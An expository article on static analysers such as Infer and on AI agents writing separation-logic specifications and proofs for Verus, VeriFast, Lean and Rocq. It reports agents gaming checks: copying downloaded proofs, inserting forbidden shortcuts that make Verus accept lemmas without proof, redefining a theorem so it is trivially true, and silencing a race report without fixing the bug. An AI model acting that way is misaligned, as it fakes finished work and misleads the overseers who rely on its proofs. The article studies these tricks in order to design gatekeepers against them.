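Version 1.2 of Infer came out in June 2024, and version 1.3 followed in May 2026. According to the release notes for Infer 1.3, the developers have removed the original bi-abduction checker, and users should switch to Pulse. (Bi-abduction itself remains useful for inferring summaries in Pulse's logic.)

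Pulse now also reports some recursive calls that would never end, and pointers that the code both compares with null and uses unsafely. A check for infinite loops is experimental and off by default. The developers plan to phase out the checker for buffer overruns, which occur when code reads or writes past the end of an array.

Version 1.3 can also analyse Python and Swift. In Python, it mainly looks for asynchronous operations that the program starts but never waits for. In Swift, it mainly looks for objects that keep each other in memory after the program has finished with them. Support for Rust is experimental.

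According to Infer's website, Meta runs it on every code change in many projects, including Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon, Spotify and Mozilla were using it by 2019. *InferFix* (2023), which describes a system that uses language models to repair bugs reported by Infer, names Microsoft as another user. Microsoft also developed InferSharp, which makes Infer work on C#.

### What a clean report means

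Infer's record shows that a tool can apply reasoning based on separation logic to tens of millions of lines of code and to thousands of diffs a day, but not that proofs scale that far. RacerD's developers gave up on proof to meet a deadline, and Pulse was never meant to prove code safe. If Infer reports nothing on a diff, it has found no new bug that its rules allow it to report, among the types it checks and on the paths it examined.

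Infer's reports can be a poor guide to whether code is secure. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three versions of Infer on 20,000 snapshots of open-source C and C++ projects. Half of the snapshots contained a known vulnerability, and the other half contained the fix. A snapshot counted as flagged if Infer reported anything in the relevant changed files. Version 1.3 flagged 8.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 8.9% of the fixed ones. It reported nothing for 17,879 snapshots, and almost exactly half of those (8,931) were vulnerable, so a clean report gave no information about whether the vulnerability was there. Version 1.2 did somewhat better, flagging 10.2% of the vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of the fixed ones.

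This isn't a fair test of everything Infer does, because many security holes are outside its scope. For example, a vulnerability in Slurm, a program that manages computing clusters, came from opening a file before switching to the right user's permissions. Infer's memory checks would not be expected to find that.

Some of the clean reports also came from code that Infer had not analysed. Infer collects source files by observing how a project is built, and if the build goes wrong, it may collect nothing and still produce a valid, empty report. On Slurm, Infer 1.2 gave 298 warnings in the file with the vulnerability, while versions 1.1 and 1.3 collected no files and gave none. For 4,120 of the snapshots, version 1.3 collected no files on the first attempt, but the final result still counted as a success. Engineers at Meta maintain the builds that Infer depends on, so the problem is probably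 rarer there. Anyone who relies on a clean report should first check that the tool analysed the changed files.

### When the programmer is an agent

Infer's developers designed its reports for people who dislike interruptions and soon ignore a tool that wastes their time. A code agent can act on every report at any hour, so it could work through the nightly list that Facebook's programmers ignored. But someone would have to check each fix, and the code it changes may have worked for years.

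There is also less reason to limit reports to the changed files, a policy that could hide errors like the one in open_with_bonus. An agent can easily check a second file, and its edit directly causes such an error.

Speed still matters, because an agent may rerun the analysis after every attempt. At 15 minutes per run, ten attempts take two and a half hours. But an agent could wait for one slow, thorough run at the end. RacerD analysed more than half of all diffs in less than 12 minutes each, but it took about 130 minutes to analyse the whole Android app, which would be far too long for a person waiting to finish a review.

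False alarms are less of a problem if an agent can test them. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes an agent that tries to trigger each reported bug by running the code. The agent succeeded for 32 of 47 resource-leak warnings from Infer, and for 293 of 475 null-pointer warnings from Infer and another analyser, SonarQube. The remaining warnings may be false, or the agent may have failed to trigger a real bug.

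With such an agent, a company could let its analysers report much more. On the old version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X found but did not report 280 latent null-pointer issues. Le and colleagues thought most were false alarms but some might be worth fixing. A person wouldn't want to read all 280, but an agent could try to trigger each one and report only those it managed to trigger.

Researchers have published few measurements of Infer on AI-written code. The closest is Lin and colleagues' experiment with Pulse and AI-rewritten C functions. Facebook's numbers come from code that people wrote, mostly in the 2010s, and agents may make different mistakes. RacerD, for instance, relies on programmers using simple locks, as Facebook's Android engineers mostly did.

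An agent that fixes every reported bug can still leave similar bugs in place, because a checker may report only some of them. *Fixed or Deleted* (2026) tested checkers on pull requests with 31 planted defects. One checker, CodeAssure, only partly identified seven of the defects, and in one pull request it flagged only one of four broken calls.

The fix rate would also stop being a useful measure. It was informative at Facebook because programmers could ignore reports that seemed wrong or unimportant. An agent told to clear every report would push the fix rate towards 100% for any check, even a useless one. Companies would need other evidence that the reports were worth acting on, such as how many of the reported bugs an agent could trigger.

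Agents can also clear a report without fixing the bug. Suppose RacerD reports a race between a deposit method and a withdrawal method, neither of which uses a lock. An agent could give each method a different lock. The two methods could still run at the same time and lose a deposit, but RacerD would report nothing because each method now holds a lock. A verifier based on concurrent separation logic would reject this edit because the balance can't belong to the invariants of two locks at once, but someone would first have to write those invariants.

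## Can language models write the annotations that separation-logic verifiers need?

Lock invariants are one kind of annotation, the text that programmers add to code for a verifier. Annotations include the specification and hints that guide the proof. The hints alone can be longer than the program.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, give the example of append_tail, a C function that adds a node to the end of a linked list. In outline, it works like this:

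```
append_tail(head, val):
    new = a new node that holds val and nil
    if head = nil: return new
    curr = head
    while curr.next ≠ nil:
        curr = curr.next
    curr.next = new
    return head
```

The C version of append_tail has 16 lines. Its precondition is list(head) and its postcondition is list(result), so the specification requires only that the function return a well-formed list when given one. A function that returned head unchanged would also meet it. Even so, verifying append_tail with VeriFast, a separation-logic verifier from KU Leuven, takes 34 lines of auxiliary annotation.

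### What the 34 lines do

VeriFast steps through each function with symbols in place of actual values. *Foundational VeriFast* (2026) explains that the tool represents memory as a list of chunks, each either a single cell or a predicate such as list(head). Verification fails if the code accesses a cell without a matching chunk.

At the start of append_tail, the only chunk is list(head). The loop condition reads head.next, which has no chunk of its own, so the programmer has to write a command to open (VeriFast's word for unfold) list(head). Opening replaces it with chunks for the first node and the list of remaining nodes. Closing reverses this, and is needed at the end of the function because the postcondition requires the single chunk list(head). VeriFast can insert some of these commands itself, but it can't open everything, because opening a list of unknown length leaves another list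 to open.

The loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier checks its body once, assuming only the invariant, and the body must make the invariant true again. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the invariant for append_tail is

lseg(head, curr) \* curr ↦ v, next \* list(next)

Suppose the list has nodes at addresses 10, 42 and 70, and curr is 42. The first part of the invariant covers the node at 10, the second the node at 42, and the third the node at 70. The loop never revisits the nodes it has passed, but the invariant must still include them, or the verifier could not prove that the function returns the whole list. Bi-abduction can guess invariants for common list shapes, but no algorithm can find one for every loop.

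After each pass, the chain from head to curr has to grow by one node at its right end. This is the kind of step that Elad and colleagues showed to be impossible with opening and closing alone, so the programmer has to state and prove a lemma:

lseg(x, y) \* lseg(y, z) \* list(z) implies lseg(x, z) \* list(z)

The lemma is false without the list(z) on the left. Without it, the two chains could form a ring when z is the same address as x, but lseg(x, x) describes no cells. The proof is by induction, with the lemma calling itself on the chain that starts one node later. The programmer must call the lemma at each point where the proof of append_tail relies on it.

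This work adds up. Fan and colleagues cite Amazon's verification of its cloud authorization engine, which used Dafny and took four expert person-years.

### One attempt with VeriFast

Fan and colleagues tested whether language models could write such annotations for 303 functions from 60 C programs. Fifty came from VeriFast's public repository, and the researchers wrote the other ten, so no model could have seen those ten in training.

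They first ran pilot tests on the 45 functions in the new programs, comparing eight prompting methods and ten models. The best prompt handled one function at a time and included passages from VeriFast's tutorial and example programs, chosen by keyword. The full study used this prompt with the three best models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model received every function in three versions, which described the intended behaviour in increasing formal detail:

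| Description of intended behaviour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comments | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% |
| Formal precondition and postcondition | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| The same, plus details such as integer bounds | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% |

VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs. The models preserved the code's behaviour in 91% of cases and kept the specification equivalent or made it stronger in 92%. More than half of the changes to code were compilation errors, such as references to header files that don't exist.

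Verification failed most often for functions with loops or concurrency. VeriFast accepted about half of the outputs for functions that needed only simple reasoning about memory, but just 11.4% for functions with loops and 12.3% for concurrent functions.

To find out why outputs failed, Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of them by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were errors of logic, such as an invariant too weak to support the postcondition. The other 94% were mistakes in using VeriFast. Some annotations didn't compile, while others were logically correct but left out a step that VeriFast can't do automatically. In just over half of all errors, a required chunk was missing from VeriFast's list, often because the model had failed to open or close a predicate. The repaired outputs came mostly from functions with low success rates, so the mix of errors may differ for easier code.

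The study gave models from 2024 and early 2025 one attempt per function, and they could not run VeriFast or see its error messages. A person annotating append_tail under the same conditions would probably forget a command too. A code agent can run the verifier and try again, which should help most with forgotten commands like this.

### When the agent can run the verifier

Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, gave agents that opportunity with Verus, the verifier for Rust. They took 849 functions and lemmas from eight verified systems, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software, and deleted their proofs. The agents received the specifications and the statements of any lemmas that the original proof had used. Each model worked under whichever of two agent designs suited it better:

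| Model | Tasks proved |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% |

The weaker models did best with an elaborate system that planned each step and offered specialised advice, while Sonnet 4.5 did best with an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus, read its standard library and check its own work for forbidden shortcuts. This simpler setup took about seven minutes per task.

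Memorised proofs can't explain this result. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the tasks from one of the systems, an operating system called Atmosphere, which was not public when the experiments began. It also completed proofs for 23 of 25 functions that Atmosphere's developers had left with missing or incomplete proofs, at an average cost of $8.45 each.

Sometimes a proof was missing because the statement was false. One Atmosphere lemma stated that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest doesn't contain that element. After Verus rejected several attempted proofs, Sonnet 4.5 found a counterexample, the sequence [1, 1], and proposed requiring that the sequence have no duplicates. The developers agreed with this correction and four others in the same file.

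Newer models do even better. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 proved 93.9% of the 849 tasks, at an average cost of $13.65.

Feedback works for separation logic too. When Claude Opus 4.7 proved the 4,257 Iris lemmas for Kan and colleagues, the proof checker returned the line where each failed attempt broke and what was left to prove. The model proved 79% of the lemmas on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 retries. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in the unfinished Lean version of Iris, though similar proofs existed in Rocq. Iris is at least as specialised as VeriFast, so the gaps in tool knowledge that Fan and colleagues found are probably much smaller in current models.

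### What Rust takes off the list

The 81% and the 31.4% are not directly comparable, because Rust's compiler checks some of the properties that VeriFast needs annotations to prove. In a Rust version of append_tail, each node would normally own the next one. The compiler would then guarantee that the list has no cycles and that no other part of the program can change it while the function runs. These guarantees cover nearly everything that the 34 lines of annotation prove about the C version.

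The VeruSAGE tasks are therefore mostly about other things, such as arithmetic, sequences and the states a system can reach. They average only 0.08 loops per task. Yang and colleagues also left out code that uses Verus's ghost permissions or its special notation for concurrent protocols, both of which they considered extremely complex and rarely used.

*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested these features. In 42 of its 75 tasks, the agent had to restore ghost code around an atomic instruction, such as the code that takes memory out of a lock's invariant when a thread acquires the lock. In the other 33, it had to prove that a step of a concurrent protocol preserves the protocol's invariants.

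GPT-5.6 Luna, run in four different coding agents with 20 minutes per task, solved 75% to 85% of these tasks. But when Ribeiro and colleagues removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the model repaired only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. All seven tasks that no agent solved involved atomic instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of those tasks, but repaired only one of the seven modules that were still unsolved. The models had to restore existing proofs of existing designs, so these results don't show whether they could have designed the invariants.

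### When the lemmas are missing too

Anyone verifying new code has to find the lemmas as well as prove them. Silva and colleagues give the example of a short function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice. Its original proof relies on 17 lemmas.

To measure how much this matters, Silva and colleagues removed progressively more of finished Verus proofs. At the easiest level, one lemma lacks a proof. At the hardest, the agent gets the function or theorem and its specification, but none of the supporting lemmas. With a budget of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved 52 of 60 targets at the hardest level. On average it restated only 11% of the original lemmas, and it often divided up the proof differently.

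All eight failures were on long proofs. The longest shows that four controllers managing a shared cluster of servers are safe and eventually reach a stable state. The original proof has 655 lemmas, and GPT-6 Sol succeeded only when it had nearly all of them. The model reliably solved only 35% of the levels, as opposed to targets, but this figure depends heavily on a few huge proofs. The controller proof alone accounts for almost a third of all the levels tested. The $5 budget was also a limit, since 88 of the model's 107 failed attempts ended when the money ran out.

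The agents also tried to avoid writing the proofs themselves. In an early run with internet access, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original proofs and copied them in 11 attempts. In later runs without access, it used forbidden shortcuts in 13% of attempts, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna did so in 24%. Most often, they restored a missing lemma with a command that makes Verus accept it without proof. Verus alone would have passed these files, but a separate checker flagged them, and the agents then usually replaced the shortcut with a real proof.

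### Writing the specification itself

In the Verus tests, the agents started from specifications that people had written. Most production code has none. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, describe Spec-Agent, a system built at Bloomberg that writes preconditions and postconditions for existing C++ functions. It works in a loop:

1. Analyse the function and run its tests to see whether it has loops or uses the heap, and choose a suitable logic. Code that allocates memory gets separation logic.
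2. Ask a language model for a precondition and a postcondition.
3. Turn them into checks that run with the program. For a separating conjunction, the check records which addresses each side uses and tests that they don't overlap.
4. Run the function on many automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing.
5. If an input breaks a check, show it to the model and ask for a new version.

Suppose the model proposes the first section's false specification of transfer, which doesn't require the accounts to be separate. If the fuzzer passes the same account twice, the postcondition fails, and the model receives that call as a counterexample.

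Suresh and colleagues ran Spec-Agent on 651 functions from BDE, a collection of basic C++ libraries, and 508 from BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. With its best model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Spec-Agent produced specifications that passed all the tests for 86% of the BDE functions and 78% of the BlazingMQ functions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached 81% and 67%, at about ten times the token cost.

These results are weaker than they may appear. Spec-Agent tests its specifications but doesn't prove them, and it selects them with the same fuzzer it uses to test them. In a more independent check, two experts read 100 specifications from each codebase and found no false ones. But about 6% of the passing specifications for BDE and 17% of those for BlazingMQ were useless because they amounted to "true", which any function satisfies. Few of the passing specifications used separation logic. For another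 model, Qwen3.5, Suresh and colleagues report that the share using it was about 12% for BDE and 8% for BlazingMQ.

### One specification for testing and proof

Testing a specification before trying to prove it can also save people time. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this with a memory allocator in pKVM, a hypervisor Google developed for Android. pKVM isolates virtual machines that handle sensitive data from the phone's main operating system, so that an attacker who controls one can't read the other's memory. Google's developers had written the allocator without verification in mind.

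Aamer and colleagues wrote its specification in CN, a separation-logic language for C. One tool turned the specification into checks that run with the program, another generated test inputs from it, and a verifier tried to prove that the program meets it.

The function chunk_install, for example, splits a block of memory in two and inserts the new block into a linked list. The first version of its precondition covered the allocator's own data and the block before the new one. When the researchers ran the program, a check failed because the function also updates a pointer in the next block, which the precondition had left out. After they added that block, the test generator produced a call in which the new block was at address 0, outside the block it was supposed to come from, because the precondition set an upper limit on the address but no lower one.

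The checks exposed more than 20 such mistakes in the specifications. Because these were found early, proof work could focus on the hard parts, such as a lemma about dividing one region of memory into four. The work also uncovered four bugs in the allocator, which Google's team fixed. In one, a request for 2⁶⁴ − 7 bytes wrapped around to 0, and the allocator returned a valid pointer to an empty block.

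The finished proof covers 913 lines of C, with 1,846 lines of specification and 735 lines of proof hints. It assumes that two functions in a lower layer are correct. CN doesn't yet support concurrency, which matters less here because one lock protects the allocator's data.

People wrote all of this, but Aamer and colleagues suggest that the same feedback could guide AI tools. It would help with a problem Fan and colleagues noted, that VeriFast's messages about memory often don't point to the real cause of a failure. A failed run gives an agent an actual memory address and the sequence of calls that led to it. The checks are also fast. A test of the allocator inside the running hypervisor took 0.05 seconds.

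### Dividing the work in C++

BRiCk, a verification system for C++, already combines automatic proof with language models. In *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification using Rocq*, Beringer, Haag and colleagues describe how their company, SkyLabs AI, uses it. A tool translates C++ source code into a form that the proof assistant Rocq can process, and a logic built on Iris supplies the proof rules. Ordinary algorithms handle the routine steps, such as function calls and straight-line code. They call a language model only when they cannot proceed, typically where a loop invariant is needed.

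In one example from BRiCk's developers, the proof gets stuck with the model's first invariant because it requires i = n. This is a common gap. When a loop that runs while i < n stops, the verifier can conclude only that i is at least n, so the invariant must also include i ≤ n. A model that sees only the original question may repeat the mistake, so the developers give it the failed attempt and the point where the proof got stuck.

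The targets are production code, including device drivers, a blockchain and a small hypervisor called NOVA. Beringer and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the models' suggestions work. For now, the researchers leave specifications and high-level abstractions to people, but they expect agents to take on some of that work later.

### Which costs remain

Proof hints have become cheap for single functions. In the Verus tests, an agent given a correct specification could often write them for between 50 cents and $15. The evidence for C and C++ is weaker because the one large test of a separation-logic verifier for C used old models without feedback.

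Models' ability to write specifications is harder to judge. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification allowed every correct example and could not prove that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, at 28%. But when the researchers checked whether Gemini could prove that their own specifications allowed every correct example, only 30% passed. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of proving hundreds of examples at least as much as bad specifications. The test also left out memory, so it doesn't cover footprints or aliasing.

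Specifications make up about 70% of the annotation in the pKVM proof, but a person may not need to write all of them. Most describe internal functions. If an agent gets one of these specifications wrong, the function or one of its callers will usually fail to verify, and the agent can try again. Invariants for shared state are harder to leave to agents, as the xv6 proof showed, because many functions depend on the same choice of invariant. Nothing in the proof checks the specifications of the two functions that the rest of the system calls to allocate and free memory. Someone who knows what the allocator is for has to read those specifications, along with the definition of a valid allocator that both rely on.

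## How large are the programs that AI has proved safe?

The pKVM allocator and xv6 each have fewer than 7,000 lines of code. In October and November 2026, three groups published AI-written proofs about other programs, and two of the groups produced millions of lines of proof. All three worked on binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces and a processor runs. VeriFast and Verus check source code, so their users must also trust the compiler.

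### From fuzz tests to theorems

The largest project came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team included Dino Distefano, who helped develop bi-abduction, and Nickolai Zeldovich, who worked on the xv6 proof.

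The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. For each library, programmers had already written at least one entry point, a small function that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the library. An entry point for the bank's transfer function might look like this:

```
test_one_input(data, size):
    if size < 24: return
    create accounts 0 to 999, each holding 100
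    i, j, n = three numbers read from data, with i and j below 1,000
    transfer(account i, account j, n)
    assert that the balances still sum to 100,000
```

A fuzzer runs this function on many inputs and watches for crashes and failed assertions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the team automatically converted such tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property to be proved as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

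The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. The theorem for the entry point above is true if transfer does its second read after its first write, but false if transfer has the self-transfer bug, because some inputs make i and j equal.

This method avoids much of the work of writing specifications, since the tests already exist. But the specifications are often weak. If an entry point for a JSON reader contains no assertions about the result, a reader that ignored its input and returned nothing would pass.

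The theorem also covers only what the entry point does. If a library has 50 public functions and the entry point calls three of them, the other 47 could contain any bug. An application might also call those three in an order that the entry point never uses.

A theorem about a complete test program provides no guarantees about calls to the same functions from other applications, whereas a specification for each function would. The proof probably contains lemmas about individual functions, but developers would have to extract them and show that their own calls satisfy the lemmas' conditions.

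### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and others were logic errors. Anthropic reports that some had gone unnoticed for years.

A proof attempt can expose such bugs because it must cover every write on every path. If the program writes to position k of a 100-byte buffer, the proof must show that k is between 0 and 99. When the known facts don't imply this, either the prover has missed a lemma or some input makes k too large.

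Where a bug violated the property, the original program could not be proved to satisfy it, so the finished proof must be about a corrected program. The library's users benefit only once they install a version with the fix.

### The machine in the theorem

The theorems describe binaries for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of a Linux process. Each program is statically linked, meaning its file includes a copy of every library function it uses. The binaries use musl, a compact alternative to the C library glibc. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the things the proofs don't cover.

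Few people run the libraries under these conditions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that most users have x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries dynamically against glibc. Their computers therefore run different machine instructions from those the theorem covers.

The proofs are still good evidence about the shared source code. If a C function writes past the end of a buffer, it will usually do so on every processor, so the RISC-V proof would fail. The proofs are weaker evidence about bugs that depend on the compiler or the C library.

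Suppose an entry point calls memcpy on overlapping memory regions, as Flash did, and the memcpy in its binary copies upwards. The program runs correctly, so a proof about that binary can succeed. The same source code could fail with a memcpy that copies downwards. A source-level verifier would reject the call in both cases, because it violates memcpy's specification.

### Two proofs with fuller specifications

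The team also tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, which a program that returned nothing would fail to meet.

Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The proof relies on a formal description of what each Python command does. That description could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

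The interpreter is the only part of the project where Claude wrote both the program and the proof. Claude could therefore choose a design that was easy to verify, and Rust's ownership rules kept much of the memory separate. Agents that edit an existing C program have neither advantage.

### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs for the 123 libraries, written in Rocq, a proof assistant, total about 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. For cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, about 630,000 lines of proof cover 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code.

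The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that people verified by hand. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, a proof-to-code ratio of 23 to 1, and took 20 person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

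| Program | Size | Lines of proof | Ratio | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line | The kernel does what its specification requires |
| pKVM allocator | 913 lines of C | 735 (hints only) | 0.8 per line | The allocator meets its specification |
| cJSON entry point | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | 1,600 per line | The program doesn't crash |
| A binary from the same project | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction | The program doesn't crash |

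The ratios in the table don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that Claude's proofs are 70 times as long as they should be. The original seL4 proof is about C source code, while the cJSON proof is about machine instructions. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, 630,000 lines would cover about 19,000 instructions. That is nearly 50 instructions for each of the 391 lines of C, far more than a compiler usually produces, so much of the proof is probably about other code in the same binary, such as the C library.

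The specifications differ in the other direction, since proving that a kernel does everything its specification requires takes much more work than proving that a program doesn't crash. The pKVM ratio is low because an SMT solver did most of the reasoning, and its steps don't appear in the file.

People also have a reason to keep proofs short, since they have to write and maintain them, whereas an agent can repeat the same argument a thousand times. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. A long proof takes more computing time to produce and check, but it is as reliable as a short one.

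Sources also disagree on line counts. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same total as OpenNET, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

Instruction count is a better guide to size. A binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions contains at most 72 kilobytes of code. If 33 lines per instruction is typical, the average binary in the project has about 23,000 instructions. The project therefore covers many small programs. Facebook's analysers prove much less, but they handle single codebases with tens of millions of lines.

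### Keeping memory apart without variables or types

In machine code, memory is one long row of bytes that holds the program's instructions, its global data, the heap and the stack (where functions keep local data and the addresses they return to). Here is transfer in RISC-V instructions, with a, b and n in the registers a0, a1 and a2:

```
ld   t0, 0(a0)       read 8 bytes, starting at address a
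ld   t1, 0(a1)       read 8 bytes, starting at address b
sub  t0, t0, a2      subtract n from the first balance
sd   t0, 0(a0)       write 8 bytes, starting at address a
add  t1, t1, a2      add n to the second balance
sd   t1, 0(a1)       write 8 bytes, starting at address b
ret                  return to the caller
```

The condition a ≠ b is no longer enough. If a is 1000 and b is 1004, the two balances share bytes 1004 to 1007, so the second write damages the first balance. The proof needs a + 8 ≤ b or b + 8 ≤ a. It also has to show that neither write reaches the stack. Otherwise the function could overwrite the address its caller will return to, which is how attackers have often taken over programs.

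Separation logic handles this in the same way as before. If a ↦₈ A means that the eight bytes from address a hold the number A, the precondition is

a ↦₈ A \* b ↦₈ B

and the frame rule protects the stack, the instructions and everything else. The alternative is to keep an explicit list of address ranges and prove by arithmetic that each write stays outside all the ranges that must not change. This takes much more bookkeeping, but it is sound, and an agent that produces 600,000 lines of proof can afford it.

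Every proof at this level needs one of these framing arguments, or something equivalent. Without one, each write could have changed anything, and the proof couldn't get past the first few instructions. The results therefore show that a person or an agent found a way to do framing for machine code, not that large proofs can do without it.

A proof about a whole binary also has to justify an assumption made in separation logic for source code, that malloc returns a new cell separate from all the others. A statically linked program contains the code of malloc, so the proof has to show that this code never returns memory that is still allocated. Every binary linked against musl can contain the same allocator, so one proof could in principle be reused for all of them if it holds wherever the linker places the code.

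### Signal's encryption library

Google DeepMind's project covers fewer programs but proves more about them. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal messaging app. The proofs cover libsignal's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set used in most phones. One of the researchers, Tej Chajed, had earlier helped build Perennial, GoJournal and DaisyNFS.

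The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and its design is meant to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues. Among the properties that the agents proved are:

- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
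- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged new keys.
- Authentication: each person is communicating with the person they think they are.

These are statements about what an attacker can learn, and a program can violate them without crashing. For example, code that didn't delete an old key would pass a test for memory errors but lose forward secrecy.

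Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of security proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Computational proofs are more realistic, and put an upper limit on the chance that an attacker with limited computing power will succeed.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Lean. (*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as "over three million".) The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that Lean cannot check, which contain the specifications and the description of what each AArch64 instruction does. This trusted part is 0.4% as long as the proof but three times as long as the C code of seL4. The next project could reuse the description of the instructions for a different program, so it would have fewer new lines to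 review.

### How the gatekeeper works

In AlphaProof Code, one agent writes specifications in Lean with guidance from people, and other agents try to prove them without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The last condition matters because an agent can write a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the approved theorem is that transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged. An agent that cannot prove it might redefine "total" as zero for every bank. The new theorem has the same name and is trivially true, so the kernel alone would accept the proof, but a gatekeeper that checks it against the approved definitions would reject it.

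Agents do try such things, as GPT-6 Sol and one of the xv6 agents did. With a strict gatekeeper, people don't have to search millions of lines of proof for them. They still have to read the specification, because an agent helped write that too.

### What the Signal proof leaves out

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified binary is a test program, or harness, for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the Signal app, and it includes only part of the libsignal library. The library's own code is unmodified. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side channels among the things the proof doesn't cover. (Side channels are indirect leaks, such as when the time a calculation takes depends on the secret key.) The proof revealed no new flaws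 in the parts it covered.

In the harness, the proof can account for every instruction that might write to the memory holding the keys. But in the app, libsignal shares its memory with a lot of other code, such as the code for displaying pictures and storing messages, and a stray write from any of it could change a key. To extend the guarantee to the app, someone would have to prove that the rest of the app stays out of libsignal's memory, or put the library in a separate process so that the hardware keeps other code out.

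libsignal is written mostly in Rust, whose compiler already prevents most mistakes of this kind in Rust code. But the compiled file contains no record of who owns what. A proof about the binary has to establish the separation again from the instructions, and in return it doesn't depend on the compiler having got it right.

### An x86 program with glibc

In a setting closer to everyday use, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 built a Lean model of x86 programs running on Linux and proved a security property of a complete program linked against glibc. The work took six weeks, starting in mid-September 2026. The proof covers the program's whole run, from when Linux loads it until it exits. It includes memory allocation and standard input and output, so it also deals with side effects outside memory.

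The C library was a large part of the work. Leip reports that before reaching its main function, a plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. During start-up, glibc calls strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. Musl's version of strcmp has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the one glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because its programmers optimised it for speed.

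The theorem holds only for a single-threaded, statically linked program running on the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine, with a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It doesn't rule out that the program crashes or gets stuck before it reaches main, although it limits what the program may output in that case. Zellic describes the release as a research preview, and one program is little evidence of how fast the method would work on the next hundred.

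### Source code or binaries?

Leip argues for verifying binaries because it reduces what people have to trust. Nobody needs to trust the compiler, and a description of the processor's instructions is simpler than a complete description of C. The same method works for code written in any programming language, including hand-written assembly such as glibc's strcmp.

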